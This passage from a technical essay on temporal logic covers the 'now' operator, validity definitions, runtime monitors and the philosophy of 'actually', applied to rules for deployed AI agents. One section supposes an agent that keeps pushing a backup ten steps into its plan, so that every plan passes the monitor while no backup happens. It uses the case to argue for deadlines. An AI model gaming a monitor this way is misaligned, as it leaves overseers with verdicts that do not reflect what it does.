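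Laroussinie and colleagues illustrate the limit with the formulas a U b and F(b ∧ H(a ∨ b)). At position 0, both mean that b eventually comes and a holds until then. If a is ¬*refund* and b is *approval*, the formulas differ at position 4 of the refund trace. The first is true because an approval occurs at 4. The second is false because H also covers position 3, where a refund occurred without an approval. Putting N* in front of the second formula would make it agree with the first at every position. In general, two formulas are initially equivalent exactly when putting N* in front of both makes them equivalent at every position.

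Removing past operators by hand is easy to get wrong. Laroussinie and Schnoebelen first write "no problem without a cause" as ¬(¬*cause* U *problem*), which wrongly rejects a cause that occurs in the same step as the problem. They correct it in a footnote to ¬(¬*cause* U (*problem* ∧ ¬*cause*)).

If the checker accepts past operators, there is a simpler way to remove N*. *Hybrid Branching-Time Logics* (2007) replaces it with a variable that names the current position, and adds a guard to each past operator so that it can't look further back than that. In a log that marks deployment, *deploy* can do the job of the variable. Evaluated at d, the stricter refund rule becomes

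G(*refund* → O(*approval* ∧ O *deploy*))

Only approvals at or after d satisfy the part in brackets. Each guard adds a fixed number of symbols, so the formula stays short. The guard works because deployment happens only once. In the alarm example, O *reset* would be too weak a guard, because a problem between the first and second resets would satisfy it even for an alarm after the second reset.

### What the operator costs

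N* adds no expressive power at position 0, but Laroussinie and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.3) that adding it to LTL with past operators can make formulas exponentially shorter. The proof reuses ψₙ, the formula about permission switches. G N* ψₙ treats each position in turn as the first, so it requires any two positions with the same switch settings to have the same payment access. This formula uses N* only once and its length is proportional to n, whereas without N* the same property needs a formula of exponential length, as noted earlier.

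Shorter formulas can be harder to check. In model checking, a program decides whether every run of a finite-state model satisfies a formula. For LTL, with or without past operators, this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Adding N* makes it EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially. Laroussinie and colleagues write that this surprised them, because N* looks like a small addition.

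The extra complexity comes from repeated forgetting. The automaton reads the trace while tracking which parts of the formula are true. At every step it also starts another branch with an empty history, in case an N* applies there, and all the branches must accept. The lower-bound proof encodes a tiling puzzle on a grid 2ᵐ cells wide. The formula has to compare each cell with the one above it, which comes a row later in the trace. N* makes the current cell the first position, and past operators can then identify the matching cell by its column number.

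A requirement that discards the past only at deployment avoids this increase in complexity. The guards turn it into a slightly longer formula of LTL with past operators, so model checking remains in PSPACE.

For deployed agents, the complexity of checking a single recorded path matters more, because the company has a log but no finite model of everything the agent might do. Model checking needs such a model, and nobody has one for a large language model. Laroussinie and colleagues proved that checking a formula with N* on one path takes polynomial time, provided the path ends in a repeating loop. A finished log becomes such a path if we add empty positions forever after the last event. *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds* (Kuhtz and Finkbeiner, 2012) lists other uses for path checking, such as monitoring during a run and statistical methods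 that analyse large numbers of sampled runs. The statistical methods would suit tests of an agent in simulation.

The algorithm fills in a table with an entry for each combination of a starting point, a position after it and a part of the formula, beginning with the smallest parts. To evaluate N* ψ at some position, it looks up the value of ψ in the entry that starts there. A log of 1,000 steps and a formula with 10 parts need about five million entries, which is little work for a computer. The paper gives a running time proportional to the length of the path, but the number of entries in this table grows with the square of the length. If the only cut is at d, the checker can skip the table and evaluate the formula once on the log from d onward.

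Kuhtz and Finkbeiner proved that path checking for LTL with past operators but without N* can also be split efficiently among many processors. Its exact complexity was still unknown according to *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking* (2013). Adding N* makes the problem PTIME-complete, so it almost certainly can't be split this way in general.

### Monitors that move the evaluation point but keep the past

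A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows and reports a verdict on a formula. The simplest way to make it ignore everything before deployment is to restart it at d. It then has no record of anything earlier, so it checks N* φ instead of φ.

*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) presents monitors that can be reset without discarding the history. Each input consists of an observation and a signal for "reset" or "no reset". The monitor evaluates the formula at the position of the latest reset, or at position 0 if there has been none, but past operators can still refer to positions before the reset. On the refund trace, a monitor for G(*refund* → O *approval*) that is reset at position 2 accepts the refund at position 3, whereas a restarted monitor reports a violation.

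The monitor keeps two sets of states: those the system could be in if the formula is true at the current evaluation point, and those it could be in if the formula is false there. If exactly one set is empty, the verdict is certain. At a reset, the monitor merges the sets, moves one step forward and splits the result by whether the formula is true at the new position. Each state includes a bit for each past part of the formula, recording whether that part was true one step earlier. A reset preserves these bits, while a restart sets them all to false.

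These monitors can also use an assumption about the system. In an example by Cimatti and colleagues, the requirement is G ¬p and the assumption is that p happens at most once. Let p be the use of a one-time override code, and suppose the agent used it during testing. After a reset at deployment, the monitor can immediately report that the requirement is met, because the assumption rules out a second use. A restarted monitor can't do this because it has no record of the first use. If the agent does use the code again, the resettable monitor reports that the assumption was wrong, while the restarted monitor reports an ordinary violation. History can therefore affect a monitor's verdict even when the formula has no past operators.

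A company can also reset the monitor at every step, so that the verdict always concerns the latest position, as it does under pure-past rules. Cimatti and colleagues left the exact relation between their resets and forgettable past to future work.

### When test-time history should count

Laroussinie and Schnoebelen found both kinds of requirement useful in practice, so they added a new operator and kept the past operators unchanged. For a deployed agent, whether a requirement should ignore earlier events depends first on whether those events were real. Approvals of made-up orders in a sandbox should not carry over. If the agent takes over open cases from a colleague, the earlier approvals are real, and discarding them would only make the agent ask again.

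It may seem safer to discard the past when in doubt, but that depends on the rule. Suppose a supervisor can also revoke the agent's right to issue refunds for good:

| Rule | Effect of N* at deployment |
|---|---|
| G(*refund* → O *approval*) | stricter, because earlier approvals no longer count |
| G(*refund* → ¬O *revoked*) | more lenient, because earlier revocations no longer count |

N* reduces the number of positions that O covers. This makes a rule stricter if it uses O to check for a permission, and more lenient if it uses O to check for a reason to prohibit an action. Rules about spending limits and one-time codes are of the second kind, since ignoring earlier use would let the agent spend the full limit or use the code again.

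A company may want to discard old approvals but keep old revocations. N* in front of the whole rule would discard both. With guards, the author can choose separately for each operator:

G(*refund* → (O(*approval* ∧ O *deploy*) ∧ ¬O *revoked*))

Processes already under way when a monitor starts or is reset are easy to overlook. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems* (Tian, 2022) describes an assembly line that fills bottles with two ingredients at successive positions. After the monitor detects a faulty bottle, the operator resets the monitor so that it can detect the next one. But the next fault may have happened before the reset, to a bottle still on the belt, and the monitor may need the earlier observations to detect it.

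A customer's complaint can be in the same position as that bottle. Evaluated at d, the rule G(*complaint* → F *answer*) covers only complaints made from d onwards, so a customer who complained the day before could wait forever. To include complaints still open at deployment, the company can add

(¬*answer* S (*complaint* ∧ ¬*answer*)) → F *answer*

which means that if a complaint is waiting for an answer at d, an answer must come.

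The agent and its monitor both have to follow the company's decision. If the automaton that guides the refund agent's policy keeps its state from testing but the monitor restarts at d, the monitor will report a violation at position 3, even though the agent was doing what its training had rewarded.

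## Truth at one moment and truth at every moment

Suppose a company's agent looks after a customer database, and the company requires F *backup*, which means "there is a backup now or later". A single backup at or after the deployment moment d is enough to make the formula true at d, but for it to be true at every moment, backups must keep happening forever.

Logicians face a similar choice when they define validity. A valid formula is true in all models, whatever the agent does, but "true" can mean true at the present moment or true at every moment. This choice is independent of the question about backups, though the two are easy to confuse. The company decides what it wants from its agent and can write that decision into the formula. The definition of validity determines which formulas a software tool may treat as interchangeable, and a tool that uses the wrong definition can replace a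 strict rule with one that requires nothing.

### One backup or endless backups

In the following trace, the agent makes one backup, at position 4, and never makes another.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 (d) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *backup* | false | false | false | false | true | false |
| F *backup* | true | true | true | true | true | false |
| G F *backup* | false | false | false | false | false | false |

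F *backup* is true at d but false at position 5 and every later position. The stronger reading needs no special method of evaluation, because G φ is true at d exactly when φ is true at every position from d onwards. The company can write G F *backup*, and the checker can still evaluate the formula once, at d. If the requirement should also cover the time before deployment, the formula at d is H φ ∧ G φ.

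G F *backup* may still be too weak, since it allows the gaps between backups to grow without limit. In signal temporal logic, with time in hours, G F[0,24] *backup* means that the next backup is never more than a day away.

Other formulas change in less obvious ways when a checker judges them at every moment:

| Formula, true at d | The same formula, true at every moment from d |
|---|---|
| *complaint* → F *answer*: if there is a complaint at d, an answer follows | G(*complaint* → F *answer*): an answer follows every complaint |
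| ¬*refund* W *approval*: no refund until there is an approval | G(*refund* → *approval*): every refund has an approval in the same step |
| G(*refund* → O *approval*): every refund has an approval before it or with it | the same requirement |

The middle row may be surprising because ¬*refund* W *approval* can be true at a position with a refund only if there is also an approval at that position. On the refund trace used earlier, the supervisor approves at position 4 and the agent issues a refund at position 5, which sounds like good behaviour. But a checker that evaluated the W formula afresh at position 5 would report a violation.

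If G φ is true at d, then φ is true there too, because G covers the current position. The two readings therefore agree on any formula that stays true once it is true. Formulas that begin with G have this property, since G G φ means the same as G φ. Formulas that begin with O also have it, because once an approval has happened, it remains true that it happened. The readings also agree on G F *backup*, because its value doesn't depend on where evaluation starts.

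For rules that contain "now", a company also has to decide whether "now" moves with the evaluation point. In G φ, N still refers to d at every position, so the payment rule G(p → N p) lets an agent with access at d lose it and get it back. If the company instead applies the rule afresh at each position, with "now" meaning that position, an agent that has lost access must never regain it. The requirement then becomes G(p ∨ G ¬p), which might be sensible but is stricter than the original.

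### Checkers that judge again at every step

Tools that verify a design before use normally evaluate a formula once, at position 0. Practical Alloy, a guide to the modelling tool Alloy, follows this convention, as does *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) for a logic with past operators.

A monitor that supervises a running system often has to reach a new verdict at each step. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) describes a monitor for autonomous systems that plan by predicting several possible courses of events. Each rule has the form "if this condition about the past is true, then this requirement about the future is true". At every step, the monitor uses the record of past events to determine which rules apply, then rejects the predictions that violate them. The system chooses its next action from the remaining predictions.

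Ulus keeps past operators because the evaluation point moves, so the result that future operators suffice at position 0 doesn't apply.

Checking a rule on the agent's predictions at every moment is weaker than checking it on the actual trace at every moment. Suppose the rule is "if the database has changed since the last backup, there must be a backup now or later", and each prediction covers ten steps. The agent can plan a backup for the tenth step, carry out the first step, and then make a new plan with the backup ten steps away again. If it keeps doing this, every plan passes the check but no backup ever happens. On the actual trace, the rule is false from the first change onwards.

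A deadline solves this problem if the monitor counts it from the change. For example, the rule could be that if nine steps have passed since a change and no backup has been made, the next step must be a backup. The agent then can't postpone the backup again, as long as it carries out the first step of its chosen plan and the prediction for that step is right.

### Two definitions of validity

A company cares whether its own agent's traces satisfy a requirement. Validity concerns all traces, including those that no agent would ever produce. In the notation with two positions, the definitions are:

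- *Present-moment validity*: σ, d, d ⊨ φ for every trace σ and every deployment moment d.
- *All-times validity*: σ, d, i ⊨ φ for every trace σ, every d and every position i.

Every formula that is valid at all times is also valid at the present moment. The formula F *backup* ∨ G ¬*backup* ("either there is a backup at some point from now on or there never is") is valid in both senses. It would be useless as a requirement because every agent meets it, but valid formulas are useful to tools that process requirements. If φ → ψ is valid, an agent that meets φ also meets ψ, so nobody has to check ψ separately. If φ ↔ ψ is valid, a tool might replace φ with a shorter ψ.

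Different fields use different names for these notions. Blackburn and Jørgensen call truth at the time of utterance in every context "contextual validity", and truth at every time in every context "logical validity". They note that the philosopher David Kaplan called the contextual notion just "validity", which they find confusing.

Computer scientists have used the same word for truth at one moment and truth at every moment. *Verification of Concurrent Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1981) calls a formula valid if it is true in all states of every universe, where a universe is a collection of states together with a relation that determines which states are reachable from which. In the paper, a model can also have a designated reference state, which is "today" in an example about rain and can be chosen arbitrarily. A model satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its reference state, but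 validity still requires truth at all states.

By the end of the 1980s, Manna and Pnueli had switched to the definition in *The anchored version of the temporal framework*, under which a formula is valid if it is true at position 0 of every sequence of states. Manna still taught this definition twenty years later, in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #3* (Manna, 2009).

| Source | Term for truth at one designated moment | Term for truth at every moment |
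|---|---|---|
| Blackburn and Jørgensen | contextually valid | logically valid |
| Manna and Pnueli, 1981 | none for all models | valid |
| *The anchored version of the temporal framework* | valid | none needed: G φ is valid |
| Manna, for pairs of formulas | equivalent | congruent |
| Laroussinie and colleagues, for pairs of formulas | initially equivalent | equivalent |

Someone who takes an "equivalence" from Manna's lecture and uses it in Laroussinie and colleagues' sense can therefore make a mistake, even though both sources are correct. *Practical Alloy* adds another usage, calling a formula "valid in a model" if all feasible traces of that model satisfy it. The company's question about its own agent is of this kind, because it concerns one model rather than all models.

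The change of definition doesn't affect which formulas are valid in the language of the 1981 paper, because its temporal operators ("always", "sometime", "next" and "until") never look back. If a formula in this language is false at position i of some trace, we can delete everything before i, and the formula will be false at position 0 of the remaining trace. It therefore isn't valid under the anchored definition either.

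Anchoring helps with program verification because validity and satisfaction then use the same position. If φ ↔ ψ is valid in this sense, the same programs meet φ and ψ as complete specifications. With past operators, though, anchored validity no longer guarantees truth at later positions, which matters for deployed agents.

### The initial state has no past

The formula ¬Y *true*, which Manna calls *first*, holds only at position 0, so it is valid under the anchored definition but false at any later deployment moment. Anchored validity is the special case of present-moment validity in which d is always 0.

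In the following table, "yes" means that the formula is true at the stated position or positions in every model.

| Formula | At position 0, if d = 0 | At d, wherever d is | At every position |
|---|---|---|---|
| F p ∨ G ¬p | yes | yes | yes |
| ¬Y *true* | yes | no | no |
| O p ↔ p | yes | no | no |
| N p ↔ p | yes | yes | no |
| G(N p ↔ p) | no | no | no |

The third formula shows how an anchored law can fail at deployment. Suppose the company requires O *signoff* at d, meaning that someone has signed off on the agent by the time it goes into use. At position 0, O *signoff* and *signoff* have the same value because nothing came earlier. A tool that relied on this would shorten the requirement to *signoff*. The shorter formula is false at d for an agent that got its sign-off the day before, because it requires sign-off in the same step as deployment.

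### How "now" separates the definitions

Blackburn and Jørgensen compare the two kinds of validity in a language without "now" and in one with it. Their basic proof system is for tense logic with names for particular moments. For each of the four combinations, they identify a system that proves exactly the valid formulas:

| | Language without "now" | Language with "now" |
|---|---|---|
| Logical validity (all times) | basic system | basic system, with "now" as an ordinary name |
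| Contextual validity (present moment) | basic system | the same, plus the axiom *now* |

The left column has the same system twice because the two kinds of validity coincide in a language without "now". Their argument also works for traces:

1. Suppose a formula without N is false at position i of some trace with deployment moment d.
2. Keep the trace and its labels, but let the deployment moment be i instead.
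3. The formula doesn't depend on the deployment moment, so it is still false at i.
4. It is now false at the present moment, so it isn't valid there.

Step 2 requires that deployment could have happened at any position d. ¬Y *true* is therefore no exception, because it is valid at position 0 but not at every possible d. If the definition fixes d at 0, as the anchored one does, we can't carry out step 2, and past operators can make the two notions differ even without N.

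Step 2 also requires the labels to stay the same when d changes. This rules out the marker *deploy* and Blackburn and Jørgensen's symbol *now*, their simplest example of a formula that is contextually but not logically valid. A company that replaces N with a marker therefore still has to distinguish the two kinds of validity.

To prove that a formula is logically valid, their system assumes that the formula is false at some moment and looks for a contradiction. To prove that it is contextually valid, the system also assumes that this moment is now. For the formula *now*, this immediately gives a contradiction, since the moment would have to be now and not be now, but there is no contradiction without the extra assumption. In the language with "now" and names for moments, the extra assumption doesn't change the computational complexity of deciding whether a formula can be true.

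A formula can also be impossible at the present moment but possible at other times. Blackburn and Jørgensen's example is "Niels will die yesterday", which can never be true when someone says it. But the formula is true at a moment before yesterday if Niels died yesterday, because at that moment his death is still in the future.

An agent requirement can have the same fault. The formula

F(*test* ∧ X F *deploy*)

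means that there will be a test and, later, the deployment. It is a reasonable requirement at position 0. At d it is always false, since the only deployment in the trace is no longer in the future. A checker that evaluated it at d would report a violation by every agent, however thoroughly the company had tested it. The version for d is Y O *test*, "there was a test at some earlier position".

### Simplifications that fail

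Tools often shorten a formula by replacing one of its parts with an equivalent part. The payment rule shows what happens if a tool uses present-moment validity for this:

1. N p ↔ p is valid at the present moment, so the tool treats N p and p as interchangeable.
2. The payment rule G(p → N p) contains N p, so the tool replaces it with p.
3. The result is G(p → p), which is true of every trace and forbids nothing.

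On the payment trace from earlier, the original rule is false at d, but the simplified one is true. Step 2 is wrong because G evaluates N p at positions after d, where N p ↔ p can be false. At position 4, for example, p is true and N p is false.

The replacement would be safe if G(N p ↔ p) were valid as well. Temporal logics usually have a rule for inferring G φ from φ. The rule is correct for all-times validity, because if φ is true at every position of every trace, so is G φ. It fails for present-moment validity, which guarantees truth only at d. The correct way to eliminate N is to move N p out of G before replacing it with p.

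An operator might not notice the faulty simplification, because the checker would never report a violation, just as if the agent were behaving well. One safeguard is to test whether the simplified requirement is valid, meaning that every agent meets it. If it is, something has probably gone wrong.

This test doesn't catch every error. Blackburn and Jørgensen also have a symbol *today*, which is contextually valid because the time of utterance always falls within today. Suppose a company requires a second check of every refund on the day of deployment:

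G((*launch_day* ∧ *refund*) → *second_check*)

The statement *launch_day* is true at d by definition. If a tool replaced it with "true", the formula would become G(*refund* → *second_check*), making the temporary rule permanent. This formula isn't valid, so the safeguard wouldn't flag it.

Anchored validity causes the same kind of error without any symbol for "now". In an example from Manna's lecture, F p and F O p are equivalent at position 0, because both mean that p happens at some point in the trace. Inside G they differ. If a tool replaced F *backup* with F O *backup* in the backup requirement, G F *backup* would become G F O *backup*. The new formula is true of the trace with a single backup, because O *backup* remains true forever after position 4. It therefore requires only one backup, although the company asked for endless backups. The new formula still isn't valid, since an agent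 that makes no backups violates it.

Any two valid formulas are equivalent, and ¬Y *true* is valid under the anchored definition, so it is equivalent to *true*. But replacing ¬Y *true* with *true* changes O(¬Y *true* ∧ p), which means that p was true at the start of the trace, into O p, which means only that p has been true at some point.

These equivalences are safe for comparing complete specifications, provided that the checker evaluates them at position 0. Laroussinie and colleagues recommend initial equivalence for this purpose, but warn that it doesn't allow replacement under past operators. Manna's example shows that replacement can also fail under a future operator such as G when the replaced formulas contain past operators. Replacement is also safe outside the scope of every temporal operator. For instance, r ∧ F p and r ∧ F O p are equivalent at position 0, since "and" doesn't move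 the evaluation point.

### Testing a replacement

To replace one formula with another anywhere inside a larger formula, a tool needs what Manna calls congruence. Formulas φ and ψ are congruent if G(φ ↔ ψ) is true at position 0 of every trace, which means they agree at every position. F p is congruent to p ∨ X F p but not to F O p. If the formulas contain N, the tool has to test G(φ ↔ ψ) for every possible d, and N p and p fail that test.

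The test also has to use the right kind of traces. On infinite traces, ¬X p is congruent to X ¬p because every position has exactly one next position. In LTLf with the strong "next", the two differ at the last position, where ¬X p is true and X ¬p is false. A tool that applied the infinite-trace law to sessions that end could turn "the next step is not a refund" into a requirement that the session continue.

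A tool doesn't need separate provers for the different definitions, because each kind of validity can be expressed with another:

| To show that φ is true | Show that this formula is valid |
|---|---|
| at every position | G φ, at position 0 |
| at position 0 | ¬Y *true* → φ, at every position |
| at d | *deploy* → φ, at every position |

The last row assumes that every trace has exactly one deployment marker and that N refers to its position. Laroussinie and colleagues give corresponding translations for satisfiability, which is whether a formula can be true at all. A formula φ is satisfiable at some position exactly when F φ is satisfiable at position 0.

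The translations also suggest a safer way to store laws in a tool. If the tool stores N p ↔ p as *deploy* → (N p ↔ p), the law is true at every position, so the tool can use it inside G. But the stored law lets the tool swap N p and p only at d, so the tool can no longer turn G(p → N p) into G(p → p).

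## The dispute over which criterion defines validity

Philosophers disagree about which of the two definitions of validity is correct. They have mostly argued about the word "actually", which works for possible worlds much as "now" works for times. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the actual world is the way things are.

### "Actually" as a counterpart of "now"

| Time | Possibility |
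|---|---|
| the present moment, among all moments | the actual world, among all possible worlds |
| N φ: φ is true now | A φ: φ is actually true |
| H φ ∧ G φ: φ is true at all times | □φ: φ is necessary, or true in all possible worlds |
| present-moment validity | real-world validity |
| all-times validity | general validity |

The logicians John Crossley and Lloyd Humberstone distinguished real-world validity from general validity in 1977. A formula is real-world valid if it is true in the actual world of every model, and generally valid if it is true in every world of every model (Glazier and Krämer 2024, *The Logic of Contingent Actuality*). Saul Kripke's original 1963 definition of validity for modal logic was real-world validity, but most textbooks now use general validity. Morato (2014), in *Validity and Actuality*, suggests that Kripke took the idea from Prior, for whom a formula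 is true if it is true at present.

The two notions agree on formulas without A, because every world is the actual world of some model. They disagree about A p → p, for example "if it is actually raining, then it is raining". If it is raining in the actual world but dry in another possible world, "it is actually raining" is true in the dry world, because "actually" refers to the actual world, while "it is raining" is false there. The conditional is therefore false in the dry world, so it is neither necessary nor generally valid. But it is real-world valid, because both halves have the same truth value in the actual world of any model.

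Both camps accept all this. They disagree about whether the conditional is a truth of logic, and so about whether all truths of logic are necessary.

Each side can express the other's notion of validity. A formula φ is real-world valid exactly when A φ is generally valid, because A φ has the same value in every world as φ has in the actual world. For the same reason, φ is valid at the present moment exactly when N φ is valid at all times.

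### Sentences that nobody can utter falsely

Kaplan (1979), in *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, begins with the sentence "I am here now". Anyone who understands the sentence knows that nobody can utter it falsely. But it isn't necessary that the speaker is there, since Kaplan could have been in the garden instead.

Earlier logicians had evaluated such sentences at an index, a combination of a world, a person, a place and a time, and required a logical truth to be true at every index. If all combinations are allowed, "I am here now" is not logically true, because at many indices the person is somewhere else. Allowing only indices where the person is at that place and time makes the sentence logically true, but it also makes "necessarily, I am here now" logically true, even though that sentence is false.

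Kaplan solves this by separating the context in which someone uses a sentence from the circumstances in which we evaluate what they said. The context determines what "I", "here" and "now" refer to, while "necessarily" and the tenses change only the circumstances. A formula is valid if, in every context, it is true at that context's own time and world. The notation σ, d, i ⊨ φ separates d from i in the same way.

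On this definition, even a sentence without "I" or "now" can be valid without being necessary. Every context includes someone who could speak, so "something exists" is valid, although there might have been nothing at all. Similarly, "the agent has been deployed", or O *deploy*, is true at every deployment moment and false before it.

Kaplan's examples show that truth in every context is a useful property. Calling sentences with this property logically true requires the further premise that logic should capture what nobody can say falsely. A defender of general validity can accept the examples but reject that premise.

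### Zalta's argument from Tarski

Edward Zalta thought that "I am here now" was a poor example of a logical truth, because it is neither true nor false until someone supplies a context. Zalta (1988), in *Logical and Analytic Truths That Are Not Necessary*, offers simpler examples and concludes that a popular conception of logical truth in modal languages is incorrect. The argument for A p → p can be set out in four steps:

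1. According to the logician Alfred Tarski, a sentence is logically true if it is true under every interpretation.
2. For a language with "actually", an interpretation is a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world.
3. A sentence is true under an interpretation if it is true in that interpretation's actual world.
4. A p → p is true in the actual world of every interpretation, so it is logically true.

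Zalta objects that general validity skips step 3, because it is defined directly in terms of truth at a world. He also thinks defining validity this way confuses logical truth, which belongs to the theory of meaning, with necessity, which belongs to metaphysics.

Morato answers both objections. Some textbooks define truth under an interpretation as truth in all of its worlds, and validity as truth under every interpretation, which also fits Tarski's pattern. In response to the charge of confusion, Morato argues that necessity is a kind of truth, and that truth in all worlds is no more metaphysical than truth in one.

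The argument therefore depends on step 3. Tarski's definition can't settle whether that step is right, because it covers only languages without "necessarily" or "actually". Someone who thinks that being true is just being actually true will accept the step, but a defender of general validity doesn't have to.

### Hanson's case for general validity

In 2006 the philosopher William Hanson showed another way to combine Tarski's definition with general validity, by giving each interpretation a second special world. The operator A still refers to the actual world, but a sentence is true under the interpretation if it is true in the second world. If p is true in the actual world and false in the second one, A p → p is false under that interpretation, so it isn't logically true.

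Nelson and Zalta replied in 2012 that the second world has no intuitive role. The actual world represents how things are, and they see no reason to judge truth at any other world.

This reply is less convincing when applied to time. An auditor may inspect an agent long after its deployment, so the time of the audit clearly matters as well as the time of deployment. In the earlier payment trace, the agent lacks access at d = 2 and has it at position 4. The formula p → N p is therefore true at d but false for an auditor who evaluates it at 4 and keeps "now" fixed at d.

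Hanson's positive argument for general validity applies Zalta's criticism of Kaplan to Zalta's own view. If "I am here now" isn't valid because it needs a context, then A p → p shouldn't be valid either, because it needs a candidate for the actual world. Nelson and Zalta answered that even p → p is true only relative to an interpretation, and that an interpretation already includes an actual world. So the question is what counts as part of an interpretation. For an agent, the deployment moment can be part of the trace, as when the log contains a *deploy* marker, or a separate input, as in σ, d, i ⊨ φ. Both work, which suggests that this argument can't settle which criterion defines validity.

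General validity also preserves the rule of necessitation, which says that if φ is valid, so is □φ. This is the modal version of the rule from φ to G φ, which fails for present-moment validity. Hanson therefore concluded that the case for general validity also supports keeping the traditional view that all logical truths are necessary. The rule can't settle the dispute by itself, because Zalta offered A p → p as a counterexample to that view. According to Morato, Kaplan considered the rule's failure "delightful".

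Losing the rule does have a cost, because nobody can then use a logical truth inside "necessarily" without first checking that it is necessary.

### Treating another world as actual

Hanson accepted that A p → p has a special status. It is true in every world if that world counts as the actual one, and Martin Davies and Humberstone introduced a separate operator in 1980 that can express this. A defender of general validity can therefore recognise this status without calling the sentence valid.

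Nelson and Zalta objected to the idea of considering another world as actual. They argued that doing so means asking what things would be like if that world were actual. That question is about possibility, which possible worlds were supposed to explain.

Hanson answered in 2014 that the phrase was inessential. Davies and Humberstone's definition supports this, since it compares only models that have the same worlds and differ in which one is marked as actual. For an agent, the same comparison keeps the trace and its labels and changes d from 2 to 4. It doesn't require imagining what would have happened if the company had deployed the agent later.

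Hanson also argued that Nelson and Zalta's account makes it hard to explain why modal logics weaker than S5 are plausible. Nelson and Zalta had assumed S5, as metaphysicians often do. In S5, every world is possible relative to every other, so whatever is possible is necessarily possible. The temporal counterpart of this law, F *backup* → G F *backup*, is false at d for an agent that makes a single backup after deployment. An account of validity that depended on S5 would therefore not apply to requirements about what an agent will do.

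### Two conceptions of possibility

Morato thinks that neither definition is a mistake and that each reflects a way of extending ordinary logic to possibility. An interpretation in ordinary propositional logic says which basic statements are true. One way to build a modal interpretation is to start with one of these as the actual world and add alternatives. It is then natural to call a statement true if it is true in the actual world, which leads to real-world validity. The other way is to take a collection of ordinary interpretations and treat them all equally. A statement is then true in the collection if it is true in every member, which leads to general validity.

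Adopting real-world validity means giving up necessitation, while adopting general validity means giving up A p ↔ p, which looks obviously true. Defenders of general validity can still accept A(A p ↔ p), "actually, p is actually true exactly if p is true".

A storing operator avoids both losses. Morato describes one that works like Vlach's K, which stores the current position as the one "then" (R) refers to. K(R p ↔ p) is true at every moment, whatever position was stored before, so it is valid under both definitions. But "then" now refers to whichever moment the evaluation has reached, so the formula can't replace N p ↔ p in a requirement that compares later moments with deployment.

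In *The Logica Yearbook 2013* (2014), Morato argues that A p ↔ p is weak evidence for the distinction. In propositional logic, every formula containing A is real-world equivalent to one without it. Replacing A p with p turns A p ↔ p into p ↔ p, which is valid under both definitions.

This argument relies on real-world equivalence, so a defender of general validity can reply that the replacement changes the meaning. This change matters in practice, since the same replacement made the payment rule forbid nothing. Morato also limits the argument to propositional logic. With quantifiers, "now" and "actually" are often impossible to remove, as in the insurance requirement about accounts open at deployment.

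Morato rejects the compromise that "valid" has two meanings, because choosing a definition means choosing a view of whether what is possible depends on what is actual. But that conclusion is about the nature of possibility, and two people can agree on everything about an agent's trace and still need to know different things about it.

### Where time differs from possibility

All-times validity has a practical advantage that general validity lacks, because the present moves on while, on the usual view, the actual world stays the same. An agent deployed at position 2 will reach position 5, and a law that was true at deployment may be false by then. Nobody will ever have to act in a merely possible world, so it may matter little if a law fails there.

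The word "now", however, refers to the time at which it is used. Someone who says at position 5 "the agent has access now exactly if it has access" is right, because "now" means position 5. But if a company writes this sentence as N p ↔ p and N keeps referring to d, it can become false. The word "actually" rarely causes this problem, because all its users share one actual world.

Glazier and Krämer reject the usual view that what is actual could not have been different. Their main argument is that what is actual changes over time, since there were once actually dinosaurs and now there actually aren't, and that nothing that was ever true is impossible. It follows from these premises that what is actual could have been different.

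Their opponents would say that "actually" always refers to the present, which makes the first premise false. Glazier and Krämer reply with a sentence about the past, that there could once have been "fewer dinosaurs than there actually are". If "actually" referred to the present, the sentence would require fewer than zero dinosaurs and could not be true, yet they hear a true reading. Their argument therefore depends heavily on how people understand an unusual sentence.

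Their logic gives each world its own actual world, which may differ from ours. This leads to a third kind of validity, on which a law is valid if it is true in every world that is the actual world of some world. The idea suits an agent that a company restarts several times, because each position in the trace has its own latest restart. A law can be true at every restart without being true at the positions between restarts.

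### Which criterion serves which use

None of these philosophers wrote about specifications for agents, so applying their debate to such specifications goes beyond their work. They wanted to know what logical truth is, whereas a company needs to know which laws it can rely on for a particular task, and it can use both notions of validity. Williamson points out in *Conditionals and Actuality* that real-world validity makes sense "whether or not we dignify it with the title 'validity'".

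| Task | Where the law must be true | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| certify one release | at d | present-moment validity |
| reuse a specification, with "now" meaning the latest restart | at each restart, taken as d | present-moment validity |
| reuse a specification, with "now" still meaning the first deployment | at each restart, with d unchanged | all-times validity is enough |
| rewrite parts of formulas | wherever the larger formula can move evaluation | all-times validity is enough |

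**Certifying one release.** Suppose a company wants to certify that an agent meets the payment rule G(p → N p) at deployment. It can check the simpler formula p ∨ G ¬p instead, because the following law is valid at the present moment:

(p ∨ G ¬p) → G(p → N p)

The law fails at position 4 of the payment trace, so it isn't valid at all times. An engineer who required all-times validity would reject a correct shortcut. The certificate only has to be right about d, although the requirement covers everything the agent does afterwards.

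Suppose the company updates the agent at position 4 and uses the same shortcut again. The agent has access then, so p ∨ G ¬p is true. If "now" in the rule means the moment of the update, this result is correct, because the law is valid for every possible d. The update then treats any access the agent has gained by that point as legitimate, so the company should check access before each update.

If "now" still means the first deployment, the agent is breaking the rule at position 4 and the shortcut hides it. The company then needs laws that are true even when they are evaluated after d, which all-times validity guarantees.

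A company might also want one formula for the whole log, with an operator L that returns to the latest restart at or before the current position. The shortcut doesn't work for G(p → L p), even at a restart. Suppose the agent has access at one restart, lacks it at the next, and regains it before another restart. At the first restart, p ∨ G ¬p is true because p is true there, but G(p → L p) is false because L p is false when the agent regains access. The shortcut relied on N p having the same value throughout the trace, but L p can change at every restart.

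A tool that replaces one part of a formula with another can't rely only on the two parts being equivalent at d. Williamson proves that if real-world equivalents were always interchangeable, every operator in the language would depend only on the actual truth values of the statements it applies to. For the temporal version of the argument, let p be "the agent is logged in" and q be "the database is online", and suppose both are true at d.

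1. N p and N q are true at every position, so G N p and G N q are both true.
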